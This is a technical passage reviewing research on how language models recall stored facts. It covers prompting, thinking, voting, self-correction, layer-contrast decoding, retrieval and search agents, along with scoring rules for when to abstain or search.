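Abstaining wastes knowledge when the model has stored a fact but fails to produce it. Calderon and colleagues measured how often this happens in closed models by comparing each model's answers across ten versions of the same fact.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

The researchers built their test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles. To check whether a model has stored a fact, they give it a passage of about 100 words, cut off just before the name or number that completes the fact, and ask it to continue. A second version ends the passage with a question instead. The model answers eight times without generating intermediate text first. If more than half of its gradable answers to either version are right, the fact counts as stored. The passage never contains the answer, and the researchers dropped facts that were easy to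 guess.

The recall test leaves out the passage and consists of four questions. Two ask for the missing item in different wordings, and the other two give that item and ask for the subject of the passage. The model must answer each question correctly in most of its attempts. Thirteen models, each tested with and without thinking, produced more than 4 million graded responses.

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but never recalled | Not stored |
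|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

The remaining 1% or less are facts that a model failed to complete in the passage but answered correctly with thinking, perhaps by inference. Since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the facts, most of their errors were failures of recall. The Gemma models show that increasing a model's size mainly helps it store more facts. From 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts not stored fell by 62 percentage points, while the share stored but never recalled more than doubled.

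Recall fails most often on rare facts and reverse questions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and recalled 84.6% of those without thinking. For the least visited fifth, it had stored 94.5% and recalled 63.3% of those without thinking. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models had four options to choose from, so the models could recognise answers they failed to generate.

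Wording had no significant effect on average success in any of 104 comparisons. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large differences between phrasings that Yin and colleagues found in LLaMA2, because a fact that fails under one wording can offset another that fails under the other. Facts described as "phrasing-dependent" may often depend on the direction of the question or the text around it.

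In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall without it, but less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. GPT-5, for example, gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

The near-complete storage is specific to this benchmark. Developers probably favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, and the filters kept only stable facts with one clear answer. The definitions also widen the gap between storage and recall, since one success out of two is enough to count a fact as stored, while recall requires four out of four. The conclusion that recall is the bottleneck therefore holds for encyclopaedic facts in frontier models, but not for a company's private records or last week's news, which the weights can't contain.

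### Rephrasing and splitting the question

Rewording a question can help a model recall a fact by bringing the question closer to the text in which the model learned it. Developers can automate the search for a better prompt. Some of the methods that Li and colleagues survey generate variants of an instruction, score them on questions with known answers and keep the best. Others pick solved examples that resemble the new question. These methods tune a prompt for a kind of question, so the model may still fail to recall a particular fact.

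The preceding conversation can affect a model's recall more than the wording of the question. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, pressed it until it accepted a false answer, and then asked again. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation in view, and in 42 when that conversation was replaced with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. In a separate test on 47 cases, rewording the question alone raised the number of correct answers from 24 to 29, which was not significant. The benefit of a clean history was largely confined to this small model. Six larger models on hosted services answered correctly in 79 of 87 cases with the conversation retained and 75 in a fresh one.

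An example from Calderon and colleagues' benchmark illustrates how rephrasing a question can help a model recall the answer. The bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The table gives invented counts of correct answers out of eight.

| Way of asking | Model that has stored the fact | Model that has not |
|---|---|---|
| A passage about the band, cut off before the bassist's name | 8 | 0 |
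| Which bassist founded Love and Money with three ex-members of Friends Again? | 6 | 1 |
| Who was Love and Money's founding bassist? | 5 | 0 |
| Which band did Bobby Paterson found with three ex-members of Friends Again? | 2 | 0 |
| The same question, with four bands to choose from | 8 | 3 |

Both models answer the fourth question incorrectly, but rephrasing it can help the first model answer correctly. The system can ask the model to list bands that grew out of Friends Again, then ask for each band's founding bassist, and accept the band for which the model names Paterson. These follow-up questions go from band to bassist, the direction in which the model learned the fact.

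The second model just guesses again with each new wording. With options, it gave three right answers, close to the two expected by chance. If each open guess has a 5% chance of being right, 32 guesses across the first four wordings will include at least one right answer 81% of the time. A tester who accepts one right answer as proof of knowledge would usually credit this model with a fact it lacks. A live system can't count right answers, but it can check whether the same name recurs across wordings. Even that can mislead, because a model may keep giving the name of James Grant, the band's singer and guitarist, which appears alongside the band's name as Chicago appears alongside Obama's.

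Splitting a question into steps helps when the model knows the parts but has never seen them combined. To find the Pink Floyd album released in the year Picasso died, a model can first recall that he died in 1973, then that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out that year. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested models on FRAMES, a set of questions of this kind. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 8.3% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on SimpleQA, which has mostly single-fact questions, stayed below 4%. But every step adds a chance of error, so two steps that each succeed 80% of the time give a right answer only 64% of the time.

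### Thinking before answering

Thinking can also help with questions that can't be split into steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) identified extra computation as one of two reasons, based on experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made results worse.

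The other reason thinking helps is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. With thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when given that list with the tenth king removed. When given filler text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across the test sets, giving the model lists of recalled facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

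False facts in a model's reasoning make its final answer less likely to be correct. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question. In a simulation, keeping only reasoning that contained facts, all of them correct, raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. Keeping all reasoning that contained facts, whether or not they were correct, raised it to 30.2%. The correctness check used web search, though, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly.

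Thinking also changes how many questions a model attempts, so more right answers don't always mean a better system. The figures below are Zhao and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, with the net score added.

| Model | Right, thinking off → on | Wrong, thinking off → on | Net score, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | −4.4 → +26.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | −16.5 → −25.7 |
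| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | −14.5 → −20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | −73.3 → −26.7 |

With thinking on, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly doubled its right answers but added even more wrong ones. Both could rise because it had abstained on 58% of questions with thinking off. Qwen3-8B recalled nothing more and abstained more often.

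Longer reasoning is harder to justify, because Zhao and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort did not consistently improve accuracy across 14 models. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers was 25 percentage points higher at high effort than at low effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions where it had abstained at low effort. In one case, it went from "maybe in 2005" to near certainty by inventing supporting details as it reasoned. Training a model to reason can also make it less likely to abstain.

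Training can also target recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on real Google queries from 57.0% to 58.1%. They also trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on trivia questions, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on trivia and from 30.7% to 34.9% on the Google queries. Its gain on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not significant. Their reward gives a wrong answer the same score as an abstention, so it encourages guessing as well as recall.

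Models without such training benefit less. When Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 models to reason, the models more often got at least one of eight answers right but less often got nearly all of them right.

### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most common one. This amplifies the model's existing preference. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 20% each, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples increases. If it gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, accuracy approaches zero. For the first phrasing of the Toledo question, voting would return Belmopan, with six votes against three for Punta Gorda. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' expected accuracy on most problems in a hard science test.

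On factual questions, when voting removes a wrong answer, it usually replaces it with an abstention rather than the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues found that voting over 15 samples instead of using one raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on SimpleQA by about one point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by four. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by eight points, but 74% of the errors that voting removed became abstentions. For Qwen3-8B, that share was 97%.

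Agreement between sampled answers is also weaker evidence that they are correct when models reason before answering. In 74,944 samples from models with switchable reasoning, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, in all ten comparisons. More elaborate schemes did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, after correction for multiple testing.

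### Self-correction

In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and revises it. A well-known objection is that a model that can't recall the right answer is also bad at judging whether its answer is wrong. *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, supports this objection. When five models with thinking off corrected their own answers, 342 answers got worse and 233 got better. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported an error that didn't exist.

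Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that the objection is too general. They tested five models without outside feedback, and revision improved the pooled results on every benchmark. The largest gains came on logic puzzles, where a model can check its solution against each stated condition. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but made 9.3% wrong. None of these benchmarks tested plain recall, and a question about a name usually has no conditions to check, so the objection still has force for recall.

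Chain-of-Verification tries to help a model recall what it has learned by having it check its own draft. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) describes a version in which the model drafts an answer, writes a question to check each fact in it, answers those questions independently of the draft, and then revises the draft. If the draft names James Grant as Love and Money's bassist, the model should answer "guitar" when asked separately what Grant plays, which would expose the error. The method can't catch a false answer that is consistent with everything else the model recalls.

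It may also help to hide from the model that it wrote the draft. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model failed to correct "3" as its own answer to 1 + 1 but corrected the same error in a user's message. Developers could therefore submit the draft in a new conversation as someone else's claim, although the Llama results above show that models also give in to users who are wrong.

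### Decoding from the model's layers

People who run a model themselves can intervene while it generates text. A model computes each token through a stack of layers, and any layer can yield provisional probabilities for the next token. According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), earlier work located factual knowledge mainly in the upper layers. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, therefore favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for each token:

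1. Compute the next-token probabilities at the final layer and at several earlier layers.
2. Choose the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones.
3. Discard tokens that the final layer considers implausible.
4. Score each remaining token by the ratio of its final probability to its early one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Belmopan's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and Punta Gorda's from 0.05 to 0.30. Greedy decoding picks Belmopan, but DoLa picks Punta Gorda because its probability grew by a factor of 6, compared with 1.5 for Belmopan.

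In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that early layers tend to give possible next tokens nearly equal probabilities. Dividing by these barely changes the ranking, so the contrast adds little. They instead compared the model with a copy that had some layers removed, which improved factuality with little extra computation. Steering methods shift the model's activations in a direction associated with true statements. The evidence for all these methods comes mainly from small open models. *LayerCake* (2025), for instance, compared layer-contrast methods on models such as LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, partly with multiple-choice questions, which test recognition more than recall.

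### Recognising that the fact is missing

For questions with known answers and a source text, a developer can repeat Calderon and colleagues' passage test. If a model fails it across a whole topic or time period, better prompts are unlikely to help. For a live question, there are only indirect signs of whether the model has learned the answer. The system can ask the question in two or three wordings, each in a fresh conversation and at least once with thinking turned on. If the answers vary widely or conflict with related facts that the model recalls, further attempts will mostly produce more guesses.

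Zhao and colleagues derive a limit on what further attempts can achieve. If a question has m equally likely answers and the trained model holds an amount of information I about the right one, then for any method that only queries the model,

chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m

If a birthday never appeared in the training text, I is 0 and m is 365, so the system will fail to give the right date at least 88% of the time, regardless of how much reasoning or voting it uses. If the model has fully stored the birthday, I equals log m and this minimum failure rate disappears.

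A model may have stored a fact even if it persistently fails to recall it. GPT-5 had stored about three quarters of the Wikipedia facts that it failed to recall even with thinking. Whether or not the fact is stored, the next step is to give the model text that contains the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions about hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

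## Looking up what the model lacks

Retrieval augmentation means finding relevant text at answer time and giving it to the model with the question. The model can then read the answer instead of recalling it. This helps with facts the model never learned, facts that have changed since training, and facts it has stored but can't recall.

### From documents to an answer

A basic system follows six steps:

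1. Split the documents into short passages and store them.
2. Build an index. A keyword index records which words occur in which passages. An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each passage, computed by a small neural network so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Turn the user's question into a query. The simplest query is the question itself, but a model can also rewrite it, for example by replacing "it" with a name from earlier in the conversation.
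4. Rank the passages by how well they match the query, and keep the best few.
5. Number these passages and put them in the prompt with the question.
6. Instruct the model to answer from the passages and to cite the number of the passage behind each claim, so that the user can check it.

The wording of the query affects what retrieval finds. For the question about Toledo District, which PaLM 2-S sometimes answered with Belmopan, a keyword search for "Toledo capital" may rank passages about Toledo in Spain first, since that city is also a regional capital. Adding "Belize" to the query makes the system more likely to find a passage that names Punta Gorda, and the model then only has to copy the name.

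### Search agents

A single search often fails when one fact is needed to find another. To name the Pink Floyd album released in the year Picasso died, a system that searches once would need a passage that mentions both events, and there may not be one. A search agent, which is a model that alternates between reasoning and searching, can look up the year first and then the album. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) writes one-shot retrieval as k = R(q, D), where k is the text found for question q in document collection D, and the model answers from q and k. An agent instead produces a series of reasoning steps z₁, z₂ and so on, each containing its own query, and answers from q and all the steps and search results so far.

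Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe the loop that a typical agent runs:

1. The model reasons about the question and writes either a search query or an answer, each between its own pair of markers.
2. If it wrote a query, the program around the model pauses generation, runs the search and inserts the results into the text.
3. The model continues from the longer text, and the loop repeats.
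4. If the model wrote neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.
5. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches the maximum number of actions.

Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on seven question sets, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and three passages per search. Average accuracy was 18.1% without search and 30.4% with one-shot retrieval. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine several facts, one-shot retrieval did slightly worse than no search (23.5% against 25.0%). An agent trained with reinforcement learning to search in a loop averaged 43.1%. Training accounts for part of that gain, since a model trained in the same way without search reached 27.6%. With this model, searching in a loop without training did worse than one-shot retrieval, as two untrained agents scored 20.6% and 23.9%.

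### When a search is worth its cost

Searching takes time and money. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, add that it exposes a system to misleading or malicious text and can leak private information through the queries. The scoring rule with error penalty L shows how large these costs can be before a search stops being worthwhile. Let p₀ be the chance of a right answer without the search, p₁ the chance with it, and c the cost of the search in points. Since the system can always abstain for a score of 0, the search pays when

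max(0, p₁ − (1 − p₁)L) − c > max(0, p₀ − (1 − p₀)L)

At L = 1, the expected score for answering is 2p − 1.

| Chance right without search | Chance right with search | Best score without | Best score with | Most the search is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | Less than nothing |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 (abstain) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 (abstain) | 0 (abstain) | 0 |

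In the first row, searching raises the expected score by 0.40 points, so it is worth doing if the penalty for searching is smaller than that. In the second, searching brings in distracting text and lowers the expected score by 0.04, so it isn't worth doing even with no penalty. Language models sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one from a passage, whereas an ideal reader would ignore the distraction and never lower its expected score by reading more.

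The last row applies to a system that can't tell a useful search result from a useless one. Suppose instead that 35% of searches find a clear answer, which is right 99% of the time, and the rest leave the system with an 8% chance of being right. The average chance of being right is still about 0.40, but the system can now answer when the result is clear and abstain otherwise, which makes the search worth about 0.34 points.

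When a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and abstaining scores 0, a higher L can make searching more valuable. At L = 3, a system with a 0.70 chance of being right should abstain, because the threshold for answering is 0.75. A search that raises the chance to 0.90 raises the expected score from 0 to 0.60, so it is worth up to 0.60 points, compared with 0.40 at L = 1.

### Fixed rules

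The simplest policy is to search for every question. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, using Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. One search per question raised accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2% on SQuAD and from 28.6% to 41.0% on HotpotQA. It lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0% on TriviaQA and from 10.6% to 10.0% on MuSiQue. These drops are 13 and 3 questions, so they could be due to chance. But TriviaQA is also the dataset where the model answered the most questions from memory, so searching had the least room to help.

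In 2023, Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when a question concerns a less popular subject. The language models of the time recalled popular facts fairly well, and retrieved passages sometimes caused errors on those facts. Applying the rule takes little compute because a system can look up a subject's popularity, for example its Wikipedia page views, without running the model.

Calderon and colleagues found that popularity still predicts recall in newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro. But these models also fail to recall some popular facts, and a rule that searches only for less popular facts wouldn't look those up. It would also miss errors caused by strong associations, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago. And it would skip searches for yesterday's news about famous people, which a model can't have learned.

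### Searching when the model is uncertain

A more direct approach is to search when the model's answer looks unreliable. Li and colleagues distinguish retrieval before generation from retrieval on demand. FLARE (2023) and Self-RAG (2024) are early examples of retrieval on demand. FLARE checks the probability of each token as the model writes. If a probability falls below a threshold, the system searches and the model rewrites the uncertain part using the results. Self-RAG trains the model to generate markers that indicate whether it needs a search and whether the retrieved passages are useful.

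Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared eight such published methods with 27 general-purpose uncertainty measures. For each measure, they trained a classifier to decide from its score whether to run a single search. One of the best measures, maximum entropy, computes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens at each position and takes the highest value in the answer. The table also includes IRCoT, an untrained agent that searches after each reasoning step until it has an answer. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of searches per question.

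| Policy | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6%, 0 | 63.6%, 0 | 31.8%, 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6%, 1 | 61.0%, 1 | 37.4%, 1 |
| Search once if maximum entropy is high | 50.6%, 0.73 | 65.0%, 0.22 | 37.6%, 0.95 |
| FLARE | 45.0%, 2.07 | 64.8%, 1.39 | 42.4%, 2.85 |
| IRCoT | 47.8%, 2.70 | 60.8%, 2.74 | 45.4%, 4.38 |

On TriviaQA, the entropy rule was four points more accurate than constant searching and used less than a quarter as many searches. On the multi-step questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA, it triggered a search 95% of the time, so it was almost the same as always searching. Repeated searching helped more on these questions. A system that receives both kinds of question therefore has to decide whether to search and how many times.

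The simple measures also needed fewer model calls, at most two per question, compared with between 29 and 80 for Rowen, which checks whether answers agree across languages or models. High accuracy didn't show that a method's trigger worked well. DRAGIN, a refinement of FLARE that ignores uncertainty about common function words, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA (66.6%) but was poor at identifying which questions the model could answer unaided. Its extra searches may have improved accuracy regardless of when it made them.

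The 100-question example shows how the policies compare when searching is penalized. Model A is right on 50 of the 60 questions where it is confident and on 10 of the 40 where it guesses. Suppose that with searching it answers 90% of the questions in both groups correctly, and that searching deducts 0.2 points per question, with L = 1.

| Policy | Searches | Right | Wrong | Score after search costs |
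|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search, abstain when unsure | 0 | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| Always search | 100 | 90 | 10 | +60 |
| Search only when unsure | 40 | 86 | 14 | +64 |

Searching only when the model is unsure scores higher at this search penalty, but always searching scores higher if the penalty is less than about 0.13 points per search. The difference comes from the ten confident errors, which an uncertainty trigger never checks, just as detectors tend to miss repeated errors.

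### Learning when to search

Reinforcement learning can train a model to decide for itself when to search. In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues give the model a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. They exclude the retrieved passages from the training objective, because the model didn't write them and shouldn't learn to reproduce them. Without this exclusion, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

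This reward does not penalize searching, and the agent searched more often as training went on. When Lin and colleagues tested the published 7-billion-parameter model, it ran a search for every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them correctly from memory.

One remedy is to put the number of searches into the reward. IKEA, another method from 2025, gives a right answer a bonus that shrinks with each search. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, and a limit of three searches, the reward is

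- 1 + 0.2 × (1 − n/3) for a right answer after n searches
- 0.05 for a wrong answer after at least one search
- 0 for a wrong answer without a search
- −1 for a response in the wrong format

An agent's expected reward is 1.2p₀ if it answers from memory and 1.133p₁ + 0.05(1 − p₁) if it searches once. When a search raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.90, the expected reward is higher for searching (1.03) than for answering from memory (0.84). Memory is better when the search lowers that chance from 0.97 to 0.95, with an expected reward of 1.16 against 1.08. The small reward for a wrong answer after a search keeps the agent from giving up on searching when it fails either way.

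Other designers reward agents for searching more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, which rewards the agent for trying again, and Pangu DeepDiver, which rewards extra search calls. Such rewards make sense for hard research questions, where an agent is more likely to stop too early than to search too much.

Lin and colleagues avoid counting searches. Their method, AdaSearch, first trains the model to answer well both with and without search, and then trains it to choose between the two. The full procedure is:

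1. Ask the untrained model each question ten times without search. Call the question easy if at least half the answers are right and hard otherwise. Select 4,096 of each.
2. For each selected question, generate ten attempts under a prompt that allows only memory and five under a prompt that allows up to three searches.
3. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.
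4. Within each group of attempts, subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. Make the tokens in attempts with positive results more likely and those in attempts with negative results less likely. Limit the size of each update and penalise drift from the original model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for six passes through the questions.
6. Ask the resulting model each question several times using memory alone. Label the question "yes" if at least half of the answers are right and "no" otherwise.
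7. Train the model to reason about whether it can answer from memory and then to output "yes" or "no". The reward is 1 if its output matches the label and 0 otherwise, and the updates work as in step 4.

Suppose four of the ten memory attempts at a question are right. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right attempt gets +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, every attempt gets zero and training favors none of them. The method never compares memory attempts with search attempts, so a successful search doesn't make a right answer from memory less likely.

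When a user asks a question, the trained model first decides "yes" or "no", then receives either the memory prompt or the search prompt. The table gives averages over seven question sets for Llama 3.2 3B. The last column is the share of questions answerable from memory for which the model skipped the search.

| Training | Accuracy | Right when it skipped the search | Searches correctly skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
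| Search-R1 | 40.7% | 47.3% (rarely skipped) | 1.1% |
| Reward of 1 for a right answer, minus 0.05 per search | 36.2% | 41.4% | 79.0% |
| IKEA | 37.5% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| AdaSearch | 39.0% | 53.0% | 71.4% |

AdaSearch made 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1 across the models tested and was about two points less accurate. The flat penalty of 0.05 did worse, even though it should rarely discourage a useful search. An agent maximising the penalised reward would still search whenever doing so raised its chance of being right by more than about 5% in relative terms. Lin and colleagues argue that a single reward for the whole attempt doesn't distinguish a bad answer from a bad decision to search.

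The third column shows a weakness in all these policies. When AdaSearch skipped the search, it was right only 53% of the time with Llama and 45% with Qwen2.5-3B. At L = 1, Llama's answers earn almost nothing on average, and Qwen's lose points. Part of the problem is the labels. A question gets "yes" if the model can answer it from memory half the time, even if a search would make it right nine times out of ten. Raising the cut-off above one half made the model search more and increased its accuracy, as the value-of-search calculation suggests. A better label would compare the success rates with and without search, using attempts that the first stage of training already produces.

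According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), FrugalRAG trains the model to use an explicit action to end its search, while R1-Searcher++ trains the model on facts it has found so that it needs fewer searches later. *SOAR* (2026) has the agent write down what it recalls separately from what it finds, then label which of the two its answer came from. These labels let a developer check whether a search contributed to the answer.

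### Needless searches

Qian and colleagues used the term "tool overuse" for using tools to find things a model already knows, in their 2025 paper on SMART, an agent designed to reduce it. Yona and colleagues point out that standard tests hide the problem because they score only the final answer. An agent that searches for everything can score well even if it cannot recognise what it doesn't know, and this shows only when the search tool fails or returns something unexpected. They recommend tests that penalise an agent for searching for facts it knows, even if its answer is right.

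In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured over-searching directly, defining it as continuing to search after further searches have stopped improving the results. Their test has 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer as asked, and allows up to ten searches per question. For each response, they count the tokens generated, plus a quarter of the tokens read, plus 500 for each search. They then divide the total across all responses by the number of correct ones, counting an abstention as correct if the question has no answer. The table covers six of the models they tested, which date from 2024 and 2025.

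| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions, without → with search | Cost per correct response, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% → 71.7% | 176 → 828 |
| o4-mini | 62.5% → 73.2% | 722 → 1,020 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2% → 72.5% | 221 → 657 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 62.2% → 72.8% | 1,118 → 1,292 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% → 71.3% | 291 → 751 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.3% → 64.2% | 241 → 735 |

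Search helped every model, and it helped the smallest one most. With search, Llama 3.2 3B answered more questions correctly than any of the larger models did without it. Newer models recall more facts without search, so they probably need fewer searches on questions like these.

Most of the benefit of searching comes from the first few searches. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy improved sharply with the first search, peaked at about seven and then levelled off, while the cost kept rising. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high also improved accuracy only slightly, from 74.1% to 74.6%, and nearly tripled the cost per correct response, from 517 to 1,492. For OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which is built for long investigations, the cost per correct response was about 38,900.

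Poor sources also lead to more searching. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of other web pages, the average accuracy of six models fell by only 1.3 points, but their cost per correct response became 3.6 times as high.

For most models, the failures that used the most resources were on questions with no answer, because the models kept looking for one. Search also made models less likely to abstain on these questions, although one small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounted for more than half of the average decline.

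Simple prompts reduce the waste. Telling the models that they could abstain cut the average cost per correct response from 733 to 555 and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Showing them examples of good abstentions cut the cost to 584 and lowered accuracy to 69.6%. Xie and colleagues conclude that such prompts don't teach models to judge when searching is worthwhile, and that this may require further training. AdaSearch trains that judgement directly, but Lin and colleagues have tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

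## Handling retrieved text that is insufficient, irrelevant or wrong

Retrieved text can be about the right subject and still lack the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another explains that the error appears when a page has moved or an address contains a typo. The second passage closely matches the question, but a model with only this passage must recall the answer, guess or abstain.

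*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The text must also supply the links between facts. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born, but the text is sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Text that supports several conflicting answers is insufficient unless it also shows which one applies.

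The definition doesn't require A′ to be true. The room 404 story is a popular legend, but the passage about CERN still counts as sufficient. As a result, the test can be used in a live system, which has no answer key, but it can't detect a false source.

Joren and colleagues apply the definition automatically by prompting a model to list the sub-questions behind the user's question, answer them from the text and then give a verdict. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one solved example in the prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text agreed with the labels on 81%, and requires having the answer in advance. The automatic rater found insufficient context for 55.4% of the questions in MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions that supplies its own passages. The figure was about 23% for FreshQA, even though people had chosen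 its web pages by hand.

### What models do without enough context

Retrieval made the models of 2024 abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is welcome, since the text often contained the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan also report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without retrieved text and 66.1% incorrectly when the text was insufficient. The second figure covers only questions for which retrieval failed, and these may be harder, so the text probably caused only part of the increase.

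The pattern appears in the 115 cases labelled by hand, so it does not depend on the automatic rater. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context | Net score, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 14.3 / 1.6 | 9.6 / 40.4 / 50.0 | −30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 12.7 / 4.8 | 23.1 / 15.4 / 61.5 | +7.7 |
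| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 3.2 / 11.1 | 9.6 / 36.5 / 53.8 | −26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 17.5 / 4.8 | 7.7 / 19.2 / 73.1 | −11.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 25.4 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 34.6 / 55.8 | −25.0 |

Four of the five models would have scored higher at L = 1 by abstaining whenever the context was insufficient. But there were only 52 such cases, so each one moves a percentage by about two points. On the larger standard question sets, the leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time with insufficient context, and a system that always abstained in such cases would lose those correct answers. Some of those questions had only two possible answers, and in others the text supplied one missing fact and the model had the rest from training.

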